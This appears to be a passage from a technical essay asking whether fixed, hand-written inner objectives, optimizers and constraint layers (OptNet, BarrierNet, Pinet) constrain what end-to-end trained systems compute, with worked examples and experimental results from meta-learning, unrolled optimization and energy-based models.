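The theorem shows that the update rule need not limit the outcome, as the decoder view holds, but the optimizer in this construction does more than read out an existing answer. The starting weights contain a response to every possible example, and only the gradient step provides information about which one has arrived. Without that step, the network would predict zero for everything. In the wrapped predictor, by contrast, f can compute the answer before the optimizer starts.

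### Losses that hide the label

The construction works only if the label can be recovered from the gradient of the inner loss. The network predicts 0 before the gradient step, so Finn and Levine require the gradient at that prediction to be an invertible linear function of the label. Squared error, ½(y − ŷ)², meets this condition because its gradient at ŷ = 0 is −y.

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, meets this condition too. With three classes and a score of zero for each, the network assigns each class a probability of one third. If the second class is correct, the gradient is (1/3, −2/3, 1/3), and the negative entry identifies the correct class.

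Absolute error, |y − ŷ|, doesn't meet the condition. Its gradient at ŷ = 0 is −1 for every positive label, so it can't distinguish a label of 2 from a label of 7. Finn and Levine also exclude hinge loss, which penalizes predictions that don't clear a set margin, because its gradient is constant over regions too. Huber loss behaves like squared error for small errors and like absolute error for large ones, so large labels of the same sign produce the same gradient. These exclusions matter when labels can take many values, but if the only labels are +1 and −1, the gradient's sign is enough to tell them apart.

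So a hand-written inner loss can limit the outcome. If the designer chooses absolute error, a system that takes one step from this starting prediction cannot respond to the size of a positive label. However, this choice limits only the information that reaches the answer. The output network can still respond to the sign in any way, including one that increases the absolute error.

### A program in the starting weights

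In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2020) prove that if some algorithm can learn a class of yes-or-no functions from examples in polynomial time, then stochastic gradient descent (SGD) can learn it about as accurately, given many steps, a suitable network and suitable starting weights. Their optimizer, SGD, updates the network after each labelled example. Polynomial time means that the time needed grows no faster than some power of the input's length.

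Abbe and Sandon require starting weights that don't depend on which function in the class is the target. This excludes a trivial version of the claim, in which designers who already know the target function set the network to compute it before training, much as the wrapped predictor contains f.

Abbe and Sandon's proof builds a computer inside the network. Some parts of the network perform computations and are designed so that SGD doesn't alter them. Other parts act as memory, arranged so that an SGD step changes particular weights in a controlled way. When an example arrives, the computing parts determine what to store and the SGD step writes it. SGD makes no change when the network already predicts correctly, so the emulated algorithm could end up learning from a skewed sample. The construction uses random bits to avoid this. The starting weights are in effect a program, and reading only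 the optimizer's code would reveal nothing about what that program does.

The result depends on SGD processing examples one at a time. Abbe and Sandon prove that the result fails for full gradient descent, which averages over all possible examples, when each update includes a little noise. Their main example is the parity problem. Each input is a list of n values, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the values at certain secret positions. Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving linear equations, can find those positions from examples.

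Any two different parity functions agree on exactly half of the inputs. An average over all inputs therefore contains almost no information about which function produced the labels, and even exponentially small noise hides what remains. Full gradient descent then needs exponentially many steps to do noticeably better than guessing, whatever the starting weights. SGD can use the details of individual examples and can learn parities from well-designed starting weights, even with some noise.

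A fixed optimizer can limit what a system computes, because averaging gradients discards information, as absolute error does when it reduces a label to its sign. But these limits don't ensure that the system does what its objective rewards. For example, full gradient descent fails to learn parity even though the loss rewards correct answers.

### From "can express" to "will learn"

These proofs show that suitable parameters exist, but the decoder view also requires that training find them. This is easy for the wrapped predictor, since a designer can train f in the usual way and then use the squared distance from its output as the objective.

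The same is nearly true of any system that takes one step from a fixed start. Its output is

y(0) − η∇E(x, y(0))

Since y(0) and η are constants, this is a direct function of x. For each input, the outer loss depends only on the slope of the landscape at a single point. Whatever training finds, the system is a direct network written in an unusual way. With more steps, the optimizer evaluates the slope at points that depend on its earlier moves. These proofs can't establish how much those moves contribute, because that depends on the trained system.

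Training seems much less likely to find Finn and Levine's construction. It needs roughly one linear layer for every pair of cells, so ten cells for the training input and ten for the test input require about 100 layers. Their experiments with handwritten characters used images of 28 by 28 pixels. Even if every pixel were only black or white, giving each possible image its own cell would require about 2¹⁵⁶⁸ layers. Finn and Levine describe the proof as inefficient and expect that better ones exist.

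They also expect a much simpler network to be enough when the gradient does point towards improvement. Using the gradient step for its ordinary purpose is therefore an easier option for training. Their trained networks also kept improving with more gradient steps than were used in training, which the slot construction gives no reason to expect.

Finn and Levine tested whether depth matters in practice by having networks infer a cubic polynomial from 40 points using one gradient step. The networks with two to five hidden layers had about 40,000 parameters each. A single-layer network of that size performed poorly, so they used a much smaller one with 250 units, which means the one-layer and two-layer networks differ in size as well as depth. The deeper networks did better. Networks that received the polynomial's coefficients directly gained nothing from a second hidden layer. The extra depth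 therefore seems to help with adaptation rather than with representing the polynomial, as the theory predicts. But this doesn't show that the trained networks used anything like the slots, since depth could also help them learn features that make an ordinary gradient step more effective.

Abbe and Sandon say that their positive result uses specially designed starting weights, whereas networks in practice usually start from random ones. They conjecture that if a target function has almost no correlation with the outputs of random networks, neither full gradient descent nor SGD will learn it from a random start in polynomial time. They also prove that SGD fails to learn parities when enough noise is added to the starting weights and the updates, provided the network's loss doesn't change too sharply with its weights. In meta-learning, outer training chooses the starting weights and could in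 principle arrive at a program like theirs. But outer training also normally starts from random weights, so it would still have to find that program.

The expressive power in these results also depends on how flexible the learned parts are. The wrapped predictor needs an energy that can contain f, and Finn and Levine's result requires a deep network with a flexible output stage. Domke's quadratic energy met neither condition, and his systems did worse with few steps.

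## Mathematical conditions under which a fixed objective does limit the outcome

The constraint view is strongest when training has no influence on the objective. Suppose programmers write the whole inner objective and make it strongly convex, so that it has exactly one minimum. If the optimizer runs until it converges, the system is path-independent, meaning it reaches that minimum from any starting point. Learning the starting point can then change only how long the descent takes.

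It matters that people wrote the objective. The wrapped predictor's energy is strongly convex too, but a network chooses where its minimum lies.

### How quickly the starting point stops mattering

Suppose the objective's curvature is between 1 and 10 in every direction, the step size is 0.1 and the minimum is y*. Then one step of gradient descent gives

y(k+1) − y* = (I − 0.1H)(y(k) − y*)

Here I is the identity matrix and H is the average curvature matrix along the line from the guess to the minimum. The eigenvalues of H lie between 1 and 10, so those of I − 0.1H lie between 0 and 0.9. Each step therefore leaves at most 90% of the distance to the minimum. After 5 steps, at most 0.9⁵ (about 59%) of the original distance remains, and after 50 steps, at most 0.9⁵⁰ (about 0.5%).

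The *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (2023) states a looser bound, in which the factor of 0.9 applies to the squared distance. One of its two proofs uses the same curvature argument. A better step size speeds up convergence. The best choice for the bound in *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (2026) is 2 divided by the sum of the smallest and largest curvatures, about 0.18 here. With that step size, at most 0.82 of the distance remains after each step, and at most about 0.004% after 50 steps.

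These are percentages of the initial distance, so they bound the answer's distance from the minimum only if the initial distance is also bounded. In the flattest direction, a learned starting point 194 units from the minimum can leave the answer 1 unit away after 50 steps of size 0.1. With 5 steps, a starting point 1.7 units away has the same result. Programmers can limit this error by confining the starting point to a known region or by running the optimizer until the gradient is nearly zero. With a minimum curvature of 1, a gradient smaller than 0.01 means that the answer is within 0.01 of the minimum, wherever the descent began.

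A hand-written term can also limit an objective that is partly learned, provided that the slope of the learned term is bounded. Suppose the hand-written term has its minimum at m and a curvature of at least μ, and the slope of the learned term never exceeds G. The two slopes cancel wherever the descent comes to rest. At a distance d from m, the hand-written slope is at least μd, so d can't be more than G/μ. With μ = 1 and G = 2, training can move the resting point at most 2 units from m, however large the learned network is. Belanger and colleagues' denoiser has a suitable hand-written term, but it would need a cap on the learned term's slope for this guarantee to hold.

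### Learned starts for fixed problems

In *Learning to Warm-Start Fixed-Point Optimization Algorithms*, Sambharya, Hall and colleagues (2023) train a network to choose only the optimizer's starting point. The network's input is the details of a convex problem, such as a vehicle's current state and its goal. A standard algorithm then takes a set number of steps from that starting point. Training backpropagates through these steps, but it can't change the problem.

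They illustrate this with an objective that has curvature 10 along one axis and 1 along the other, with its solution at the origin. Three starts at the same distance from the origin all lead to it, but at different speeds, and training through the optimization steps favors the starts that get there faster. After training, users can run as many steps as they like and measure how much optimization remains by checking how far one more step would move the answer.

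The learned starting point can affect the outcome even when the objective is convex, because a convex objective may have many minimizers. For example, every point on the line y₁ + y₂ = 1 minimizes (y₁ + y₂ − 1)². Gradient descent on this function always changes y₁ and y₂ by the same amount, so the difference between them stays at its starting value. If that difference matters, the objective must include a term for it.

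### Safeguarding learned steps

Some systems learn the optimizer's steps as well, which makes them fast on familiar problems but unreliable on others. *Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Classical and Learned Optimizers* (2024) notes that most learned optimizers have no guarantee of generalizing to new problems. Heaton, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Safeguarded Learned Convex Optimization*, restore a guarantee by checking each learned step before using it.

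Their method pairs the learned rule with a classical fallback, such as gradient descent. The learned rule produces a new guess, and the system calculates how far one classical step would move it. This distance, called the residual, is zero only at a solution. If the residual is sufficiently below a reference value based on earlier residuals, the system accepts the new guess. Otherwise, it discards the new guess and takes a classical step from the current one.

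Take the energy ½(y − 5)² from the earlier example, with a start of 1 and a right answer of 3. With a classical step size of 0.5, the residual at the start is 2. Suppose training has produced a rule that always proposes 3. The residual at 3 is 1, so the system accepts the first proposal, and 1 becomes the new reference value. When the rule proposes 3 again, the residual is no longer below the reference value, so the system takes a classical step to 4, then to 4.5, and so on towards 5.

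The safeguard has moved the system away from the right answer because it guarantees progress only towards the minimum of the stated objective, even when that objective is wrong. The guarantee also concerns the long run. Heaton and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions about the classical rule, the distance to the set of solutions tends to zero as the number of steps grows. A system that stopped after one step would still have returned 3.

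In one experiment, a learned optimizer was trained to recover lists of 500 numbers, mostly zeros, from 250 noisy measurements. It was then tested on lists with about twice as many nonzero entries, which also tended to be larger. The optimizer diverged without the safeguard but converged with it, needing the fallback only at steps 2, 7 and 12. On problems like those in training, the learned optimizers in three of the four experiments cut computation by several orders of magnitude.

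### What convergence requires of learned weights

Recovering a mostly zero signal from a small number of measurements is called sparse coding. The measurements are b = Ax*, where A is a known matrix and x* is the true signal. A standard approach is to minimize the Lasso objective:

½‖b − Ax‖² + λ‖x‖₁

The first term penalizes signals that don't match the measurements. The second adds up the absolute values of the entries, which favors signals with many zeros. The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) lowers this objective by taking a gradient step on the first term and then moving every entry towards zero by a fixed amount, the threshold. Entries with absolute values below the threshold become exactly zero.

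Unrolled versions of ISTA learn the weights of each layer:

x(k+1) = shrink(W₁b + W₂x(k), θ)

The matrices W₁ and W₂ and the threshold θ can differ from layer to layer, and the formula does not require the layers to keep lowering an objective. But Chen, Wang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Theoretical Linear Convergence of Unfolded ISTA and its Practical Weights and Thresholds* that convergence restricts these parameters. Suppose W₂ stays bounded and the layers' outputs approach the true signal for every noiseless signal with bounded entries, at most a set number of which are nonzero. Then, as k grows, θ must approach zero and W₂ must approach I − W₁A.

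We can see roughly why by asking what a late layer does when the guess is already right. Since b = Ax*, the layer calculates (W₁A + W₂)x* and then shrinks it. It has to return x*, whichever sparse signal x* is, so W₁A + W₂ has to be close to the identity. The shrinking has to fade away as well, because no single pair of matrices can undo it for signals of every size. If we substitute the required W₂ and leave out the shrinking, the layer becomes

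x(k+1) = x(k) + W₁(b − Ax(k))

This is a correction step like the one in ISTA. The layer compares the measurements its current estimate would produce with the actual measurements, and changes the estimate according to the difference.

The result applies directly to the decoder view. With 250 measurements of a 500-number signal, W₁A has rank at most 250, so it can't equal the identity, and W₂ can't vanish. A late layer therefore can't ignore the current guess and calculate the signal from the measurements alone. The theorem doesn't restrict the early layers in this way, so they could do most of the calculation, and it doesn't restrict the choice of W₁.

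Chen and colleagues trained a 16-layer network without imposing this form. As the theorem predicts, the thresholds and the difference between W₂ and I − W₁A both approached zero in the later layers. When they imposed the form on every layer, the network had fewer parameters and was just as accurate.

But a network can converge to the true signal without converging to the minimum of the Lasso objective. ISTA's threshold is proportional to λ and stays constant, while the trained network's threshold shrinks to zero, so the network doesn't converge to the Lasso minimum for any fixed positive λ. *Learning step sizes for unfolded sparse coding* (Ablin, Moreau and colleagues, 2019) shows that, for a large class of unrolled networks, if a network does converge to that minimum, its last layers must be ISTA with learned step sizes.

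Whether training leads to that minimum depends on the outer loss. *Loss Function Design for Deep Unfolded Sparse Signal Recovery* (2025) compares two ways of training only ISTA's step sizes. Training them to reproduce the true signals failed to minimize the stated objective, while training them to lower that objective reached almost the same value as ordinary ISTA in fewer steps. So end-to-end training can lead a system away from the minimum of a fixed convex objective even when it adjusts only the step sizes. Programmers who want the objective to determine the answer need to train on it, safeguard the steps, or check that the optimizer has converged.

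### Layers that enforce constraints

Another approach is to let training choose almost everything and exclude certain outputs. Amos and Kolter (2017), in *OptNet*, designed a network layer whose output is the solution of a small optimization problem:

minimize ½zᵀQz + qᵀz, subject to Az = b and Gz ≤ h

Whenever the problem has a solution, the layer's output satisfies both constraints up to the solver's numerical precision, whatever weights the rest of the network has. The cap at 2 on the earlier one-number system is a simple case, with the constraint z ≤ 2 and the objective ½(z − r)², where r is the uncapped answer.

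However, the constraints don't have to be hand-written. Amos and Kolter allow earlier layers to supply any of the quantities in the problem, including A, b, G and h, and outer training can adjust them all. They trained such a layer to solve 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles from examples without giving it the rules. Learning the constraints is useful when people don't know them. But if the layer is meant to guarantee safety, someone has to fix the constraints before training. Otherwise, the layer guarantees only that the output satisfies whatever constraints training produced.

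*BarrierNet* divides the work more carefully. Xiao, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *BarrierNet*, use a hand-written function b of the system's state that is positive when the system is safe and zero at the edge of safety. At each moment, the layer chooses the control closest to what the network proposes, provided that

db/dt + p·b ≥ 0

Training chooses the positive number p, which can vary with the situation. It sets how fast the system may approach the edge.

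In their traffic example, b is the gap to the car in front minus 1.8 seconds' travel at the current speed. Suppose the gap is 50 meters, the car is travelling at 20 m/s and the car in front at 15 m/s. Then b = 50 − 36 = 14. The gap is closing at 5 m/s, and accelerating at u lowers b by a further 1.8u each second, so the condition is

−5 − 1.8u + 14p ≥ 0

With p = 1, the car may accelerate at up to 5 m/s², but with p = 0.1 it has to brake at 2 m/s² or more. Training can therefore change how cautiously the car drives while b is positive. When b reaches zero, so does p·b, and at the same speeds the car has to brake at 2.8 m/s² or more, whatever value of p training produced.

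Xiao and colleagues prove that the system stays safe if it starts safe, its equations of motion are known and p doesn't change too abruptly. The layer must also find a control that satisfies every constraint, which may be impossible if the brakes are too weak. The proof assumes continuous control, whereas a computer updates the controls at intervals. When they trained *BarrierNet* to imitate a controller that drove right at the safety limit, the following distance sometimes fell slightly below the 1.8-second limit. When they trained it to imitate a more cautious controller, all ten models stayed safe, while ordinary networks sometimes broke the limit.

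In another simulation, *BarrierNet* trained a robot to drive around an obstacle with a radius of 6 meters and then made the obstacle larger. The robot avoided the obstacle at every size tested, because the constraint contained the new radius. A robot controlled by an ordinary network kept to the same path and hit the obstacle.

More recent networks apply the same idea to larger problems. Grontas, Terpin and colleagues (2025) built *Pinet*, which takes any network's proposed answer and replaces it with the nearest permitted one, a step called projection. *Pinet* computes the projection in repeated rounds and stops after a set number. Equality constraints hold after any number of rounds, but inequality constraints hold only approximately, with an error that shrinks as the rounds continue. Grontas and colleagues treat violations of up to 0.001 as acceptable, and *Pinet*'s violations were below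 this limit in their main tests. An older method that corrects violations by gradient steps did not meet the limit, and on problems with 1,000 variables its violations were too large for practical use.

*Pinet* requires the permitted set to be convex, so the point halfway between two permitted answers must also be permitted. This rules out some important constraints, including collision avoidance, because a vehicle may be able to pass another on the left or the right but not take the path halfway between. In a demonstration with several vehicles, Grontas and colleagues enforced limits on each vehicle's position, speed and acceleration but left collision avoidance to future work, so the projection would accept two paths that met at the same place and time. *BarrierNet* can handle obstacles even when the safe region isn't convex, because its constraint on the control at each moment is linear.

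A projection leaves permitted answers unchanged, so a network with a projection layer can still represent any permitted behavior that it could represent without one. *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (2025) summarizes a proof of this for *HardNet*, a related design with a closed-form projection. The proof shows that if the underlying networks can approximate any continuous function, then with the layer attached they can approximate any continuous function that satisfies the constraints. *CAffNet* (2026) proves a similar result for linear constraints that change with the input, and presents it as an advantage because the constraints don't reduce the network's flexibility. For safety, it means that people have to write down every behavior they want to exclude.

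The layer doesn't guarantee a good answer either. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) points out that researchers know less about how close such systems get to the best permitted answer, especially when the layer changes the network's proposal a lot.

The guarantee doesn't depend on optimization. *RAYEN*, one of the methods that *SLP-ProbHard* (2026) surveys, enforces convex constraints without a projection or inner gradient descent. It moves a forbidden proposal back along a straight line towards a fixed point inside the permitted set. The decoder view and the constraint view can therefore both be right about the same system.

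### When the constrained variable is an estimate

A constraint limits only the variables in its formula. Suppose a car has a speed limit of 10 m/s, and a learned network estimates its speed from camera images. If the estimate is 8 m/s but the true speed is 12 m/s, the constraint "estimated speed ≤ 10 m/s" is satisfied even though the car is exceeding the limit.

Let v be the car's estimated speed and u the change in its speed over the next second, both in m/s. The layer requires v + u ≤ 10. If the estimate is 8 but the true speed is 12, the layer allows the car to speed up by 2, which takes the true speed to 14. With an accurate estimate, it would make the car slow down by 2.

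*BarrierNet* allows for learned estimates of this kind. Xiao and colleagues say an obstacle's position and speed may come directly from an external source or from a tracking network that processes raw sensor data. *Differentiable Control Barrier Functions for Vision-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2022) applies the approach to driving from camera images.

An estimator can make such a mistake by accident, but end-to-end training can also reward it. Suppose the speed estimate is accurate at first, and the outer loss scores how well the car imitates recorded drivers. At 12 m/s, these drivers ignored the limit of 10 m/s and sped up by 2. The network proposes 2, but the layer returns u = −2 to bring the speed down to the limit. The outer loss is ½(u − 2)², so its slope with respect to u is −4. Lowering the estimate by a small amount raises u by the same amount, so the slope with respect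 to the estimate is +4. Training therefore lowers the estimate until it reaches 8, where the layer returns u = 2 and the outer loss is zero.

The limit affects the estimator's training only when it is active, meaning that it changes the output. In Amos and Kolter's formulas, the gradient for a limit contains a factor that is zero whenever the limit is inactive. For example, if a car's true speed is 5 m/s and the requested increase is 2 m/s, the car stays far below the limit, so the layer sends no gradient to the estimator. A flexible estimator could therefore remain accurate at low speeds and become wrong only near or above the limit, and tests in ordinary slow driving wouldn't reveal the error.

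Designers could add a term to the outer loss that penalizes errors in the estimate, such as ½w(v − 12)² in this example. The weight w sets how much accuracy matters compared with imitation. The table shows the result of training.

| Treatment of the estimator | Estimated speed | True speed one second later |
|---|---|---|
| No accuracy term | 8 | 14 |
| Accuracy term, w = 1 | 10 | 12 |
| Accuracy term, w = 9 | 11.6 | 10.4 |
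| Accurate and frozen before end-to-end training | 12 | 10 |

The accuracy term reduces the error but does not remove it, because training still trades accuracy for imitation. Freezing the estimator prevents this trade, so training can change what the network proposes but not the speed that the layer uses to check it. This works only if designers also freeze everything that feeds the estimator. If the estimator shares a trainable image encoder with the rest of the car, training can alter the encoder's output and make the speed estimate wrong, even though the estimator's own weights stay fixed.

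This argument is based on the gradients, and the experiments with *BarrierNet* don't test it. In its traffic simulation, the layer received the vehicles' true positions and speeds, so there was no estimate for training to distort. The controllers that it learned to imitate were designed to obey the safety constraints, so imitating them would have created little pressure to distort an estimate anyway. In a real car, the strength of the effect would depend on how often the drivers in the data broke the limit and how much else relied on the estimate.

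If the recorded drivers always obeyed the limit, the incentive to estimate inaccurately would largely disappear, because an accurate estimate would never prevent the car from imitating the drivers.

A frozen estimator can still be wrong in fog or on an unfamiliar road. Designers can compare its estimate with a separate measurement, such as wheel speed, and make the car slow down when the two disagree. They can also leave a margin. If the estimate is never more than 0.5 m/s too low, a limit of 9.5 m/s on the estimated speed keeps the true speed at or below 10 m/s.

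## Experiments that change the optimizer acting on a learned objective

If a learned inner objective has a meaning independent of the optimizer used in training, optimizing it more thoroughly should give better answers. Extra steps, a different step size or a different solver should do little harm, and steps in the wrong direction should ruin the answers. If training has only fitted the objective to one optimizer, any of these changes could make the answers worse. Researchers have tried all of them, usually to make systems faster or more accurate rather than to test whether the objectives can be trusted.

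Changing the optimizer in a trained system shows how closely the learned objective fits the old optimizer, while retraining from scratch with the new optimizer shows whether the system ever needed an optimizer that worked as its designers described.

### Layers that take gradient steps as they read

Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) ran experiments of both sorts in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*. They studied a layer that some models use in place of attention, the operation a transformer uses to combine information from different parts of its input. The input arrives as tokens, such as pieces of words or patches of an image. For each token, learned parts of the model produce a key vector k, a value vector v and a query vector q. The layer also contains a small network f. As the model processes the input, the layer updates the weights of f with a gradient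 step to lower an inner loss such as ‖f(k) − v‖², then applies the updated f to q and outputs the result.

Researchers usually describe such a layer as a memory. The gradient steps store pairs of keys and values in f, and the query retrieves one. On this account, a lower inner loss means a better memory, so designers have added more elaborate optimizers and deeper networks. Programmers write the inner loss formula, but outer training determines its keys and values.

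Liu and colleagues tested a language model (760 million parameters), a model that draws a scene from a new viewpoint (114 million), and an image classifier (90 million). They first ran trained models with more inner gradient steps than in training. The inner loss fell, as it should, but the language model and the view-drawing model got steadily worse at their tasks. The earlier one-number system with its minimum at 5 behaves similarly, giving the right answer after one step and a wrong one after ten.

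They then trained new models from scratch with the optimizer's steps reversed, so that it ascended the inner loss instead of descending it. In a separate test, they fed the keys into f in place of the queries.

| Inner procedure | Language model, perplexity (lower is better) | New viewpoints, signal-to-noise ratio (higher is better) | Image classifier, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% |
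| Gradient ascent | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61% |
| Keys in place of queries | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18% |

Ascent consistently raised the inner loss, yet the models did slightly better on two tasks and slightly worse on the third. The differences are too small to recommend ascent, but these models' performance clearly didn't depend on lowering the inner loss.

### How training absorbs a reversed sign

The explanation takes a little algebra. Suppose the last layer of f is a matrix W with no added constant, so that f(x) = φ(x)W, where φ stands for all the earlier layers. One gradient step on a key k changes W to W + φ(k)ᵀg. Here g is the gradient of the inner loss with respect to f's output, multiplied by minus the step size. Applied to a query, the updated network returns

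φ′(q)W + (φ′(q)·φ(k))g

where φ′ is φ after the step has changed its weights too. The second term compares the query with the key and returns the vector g in proportion to how well they match. As more tokens arrive, the layer adds one such term for each. This is the form of linear attention, a cheaper relative of ordinary attention that adds up value vectors weighted by their keys' similarity to the query. Liu and colleagues prove that the equivalence holds for deep inner networks and for gradient descent with momentum, as long as the last layer is linear and the optimizer takes one step per token.

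The direction of the step affects this formula through g, and training can compensate for a change of sign. Suppose the inner loss is −f(k)v, which rewards outputs that agree with the value, and f(x) = wx, with w = 0 and a step size of 1. For a key of 2 and a value of 3, descent moves w to 6, so a query of 1 returns 6. Ascent would move w to −6 and return −6. But if outer training changes the value from 3 to −3, ascent also moves w to 6. The two layers then return the same output for every query, although descent has lowered the inner loss from 0 to −36 and ascent has raised it from 0 to 36.

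All three models use the negative inner product of f(k) and v as their loss. For this loss, gradient ascent with a value v is the same calculation as gradient descent with −v, whatever network f is. If the model can produce negated values, retraining can therefore recover everything lost by switching from descent to ascent. A hand-written formula doesn't determine what a layer does when training supplies the quantities in the formula.

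The gradient steps are still necessary, because they are the only way this layer carries information from one token to a later one. Without them, f would keep its starting weights and the layer's output would depend only on the current token. In Finn and Levine's construction, too, the gradient carried information that the rest of the network could read whether the step went up or down.

Other inner losses would make the sign harder to absorb. With the squared error ½(wk − v)² and step size η, descent and ascent give

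descent: (1 − ηk²)w + ηkv

ascent: (1 + ηk²)w − ηkv

Negating v corrects the second term but not the first. If ηk² is 0.5, descent halves the old weight at each token, while ascent multiplies it by 1.5, making it about 58 times larger after ten tokens. The form of a hand-written loss can therefore restrict training somewhat, although training might still compensate in another way, such as by shrinking the keys. The ascent experiment doesn't test a loss that restricts training like this.

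The choice of loss also affects what we can conclude from the harm done by extra steps. The loss −f(k)v has no minimum. In the example, a second descent step would take w to 12 and the loss to −72, and the layer would return 12 instead of 6, but its recall would be no more accurate. The language and view-drawing models rescale their weights after each update to prevent unlimited growth, but a lower loss still needn't mean better recall. Liu and colleagues attribute the harm to a mismatch between training and use, because extra steps turn the layer into a different attention operation from the one the rest of the model was trained with.

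They also simplified the inner procedure one piece at a time. Letting the steps change only the last layer of f gave the best results on all three tasks, with a perplexity of 15.93 for the language model. Stripping away everything else, including momentum and the deeper layers, left plain linear attention:

q(W + Σ kᵀv)

This version had a perplexity of 16.80, a signal-to-noise ratio of 25.73 and an accuracy of 79.54%, slightly worse than the original models on two tasks and slightly better on the third. Removing a step that reshapes each gradient before applying it accounted for most of the language model's drop in accuracy, and the deeper inner network helped the view-drawing model. Still, a programmer could write the simplest version without mentioning a loss or an optimizer, so the memory objective looks more like a way of arriving at the design than a description of what the design does.

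### Training for more than one schedule

These layers did badly when run with a different inner procedure from the one used in training. Designers who want extra steps to help can vary the procedure during training, as Gladstone and colleagues did with their Energy-Based Transformers. To predict the next token, for example, such a model refines a random guess at the probabilities of all possible tokens.

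On its own, unrolled training over N steps requires only that the last guess be right, so it doesn't ensure that step N + 1 would improve the answer. Gladstone and colleagues therefore add some regularizers, meaning changes to training that favor a better-behaved landscape:

- The step size and the number of steps vary at random.
- A replay buffer stores guesses from earlier descents and starts new descents from them, which imitates a longer run.
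- Random noise added at each step makes the descent visit more of the landscape.

A random step size should matter because a single step from y(0) ends at y(0) − η∇E(y(0)), which is a different place for each η unless the slope is zero. No landscape can therefore move y(0) to the right answer in one step for two different step sizes. A longer descent can reach the right answer with either step size, most simply if the landscape has a minimum there. In a bowl with curvature 1, ten steps of size 0.4 and ten steps of size 0.6 both cover more than 99% of the distance to the bottom, so training would put the bottom very close to the right answer.

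Gladstone and colleagues tested the regularizers on Dyck Languages, a benchmark about closing brackets in the right order, which differs a lot from the web text in the models' training data. They measured how much perplexity improved when the models took more steps, and how much it improved when the models took more steps on several random guesses and kept the one with the lowest energy.

| Training | More steps | More steps, lowest energy of several guesses |
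|---|---|---|
| All regularizers | 7.19% | 18.7% |
| Without random step sizes | −1.47% | 0.19% |
| Without random numbers of steps | 0.00% | 9.65% |
| Without noise | 17.2% | 17.0% |
| Without the replay buffer | 14.8% | 17.8% |

With a fixed step size, extra steps made the predictions worse. Removing either the noise or the replay buffer from the full set of regularizers at least doubled the gain from extra steps. The full set did best only when the model also chose among several guesses. Gladstone and colleagues explain that noise makes the descent explore more, which makes each guess somewhat worse but helps when there are several to choose from. These results come from small models on one benchmark that is hard for them. One model had a perplexity of 125.3 on the benchmark, against 33.43 on its pretraining text.

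Random schedules make it more likely that an objective's minimum is the answer the system gives, but they don't show whether the descent found that answer. With small steps, the wrapped predictor would also improve as the descent continued and would tolerate many step sizes, even though the predictor f computes the answer before the descent begins.

Across five datasets, Gladstone and colleagues found that extra computation helped more when the text was less like the training data. On unfamiliar text, the descent could be computing answers that training had not already determined, or it could just be taking longer to reach an answer that the network has already fixed.

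### What the height of the landscape tells us

Choosing the guess with the lowest energy relies on the energy's values, whereas descent uses only its slopes. Outer training adjusts the energy only through those slopes. If the values also distinguish good answers from bad ones, the energy function contains information beyond the descent path that training shaped.

The improvement from 7.19% to 18.7% on Dyck Languages is some evidence for this, but the wrapped predictor could show a similar gain. If several descents stop before reaching f(x), the one with the lowest energy came closest. Selection would then help by finding the most complete readout.

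The models in *Energy-Based Reasoners* can produce several different correct answers to the same question, whereas the wrapped predictor can't because its landscape has only one minimum. Chen and colleagues tested the models on the N-Queens puzzle, in which the solver has to complete a chessboard so that no queen attacks another. Most of these boards have several solutions. From 20 random starts per board, the models found 98.1% of the solutions that 20 attempts could have found on 8-by-8 boards, and 92.0% on 10-by-10 boards. Almost every answer was valid.

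In these models, the starting point and the noise in the descent partly determine which answer comes out, so the optimizer isn't reading out a single stored solution. The learned landscape must still contain a valley for each answer, and Chen and colleagues modified training to help produce them. They ran two descents for each puzzle, trained on the more successful one and scored it against the closest known solution. Accuracy on the smaller board was 100% with this method and 65.4% with ordinary training.

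Their Sudoku results give better evidence about energy values. The test had 422,786 very hard puzzles, and a puzzle counted as solved only if all 81 cells were correct. A single descent solved 99.4% of them. Running five descents and choosing the one with the lowest energy raised this to 99.9%. Solved puzzles ended at lower energies than unsolved ones. Choosing the lowest energy also found a correct answer more often than choosing the descent that had settled most completely, and it did almost as well as choosing with the answer key. The energy therefore held some information about correctness beyond how completely the descent had settled.

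On mazes, however, a long detour could have lower energy than a direct route, even though the task was to find a shortest path. The total energy was a sum with one learned number for each cell, and the model learned negative numbers for cells on the path. A perfect optimizer would have made this problem worse. Chen and colleagues fixed it by passing each number through a function that makes it positive, so that every extra cell on the path added to the total. This is a small success for the constraint view, because a hand-written restriction on the formula changed which paths had low energy. But Chen and colleagues knew what a shortest path looks like and could see what had gone wrong, which would be much harder for a task that people can't check.

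### Running far past the length used in training

Chen and colleagues divide each descent into segments. During training on Sudoku, the first segment has 7 to 15 steps and later segments have 15 to 21, with step sizes between 200 and 250. The system rescales its state after every step, so these step sizes are less extreme than they sound. At test time, each segment has 21 steps of size 250. Both settings are the maximums used in training, so the 99.9% result doesn't show how the energy behaves with longer segments or larger steps.

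The Sudoku test allows up to 64 segments per descent, compared with at most four in training. This raises the maximum number of steps from 78 to 1,344, although most descents can stop much earlier. Accuracy kept improving as the number of segments increased, though the gains shrank. This would be unlikely if the system merely happened to be in the right place at the end of its training schedule.

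Much of this stability comes from a term Chen and colleagues call the convergence loss, which encourages the latent state to settle only when the decoded answer is right. At the end of each segment, the training program computes a score that is high when the state has nearly stopped changing, and trains that score to match whether the answer is correct. Chen and colleagues tested this term and other parts by removing them one at a time, with one training run for each version.

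| Version | Sudoku accuracy, one descent | Lowest energy of five |
|---|---|---|
| Energy descent with a random step size and the convergence loss | 98.96% | 99.79% |
| Fixed step size | 97.59% | 99.39% |
| No convergence loss | 45.32% | 63.12% |
| Convergence loss replaced by a separate learned stopping signal | 92.42% | 95.56% |
| Energy gradient replaced by a directly learned update | 60.05% | 76.59% |

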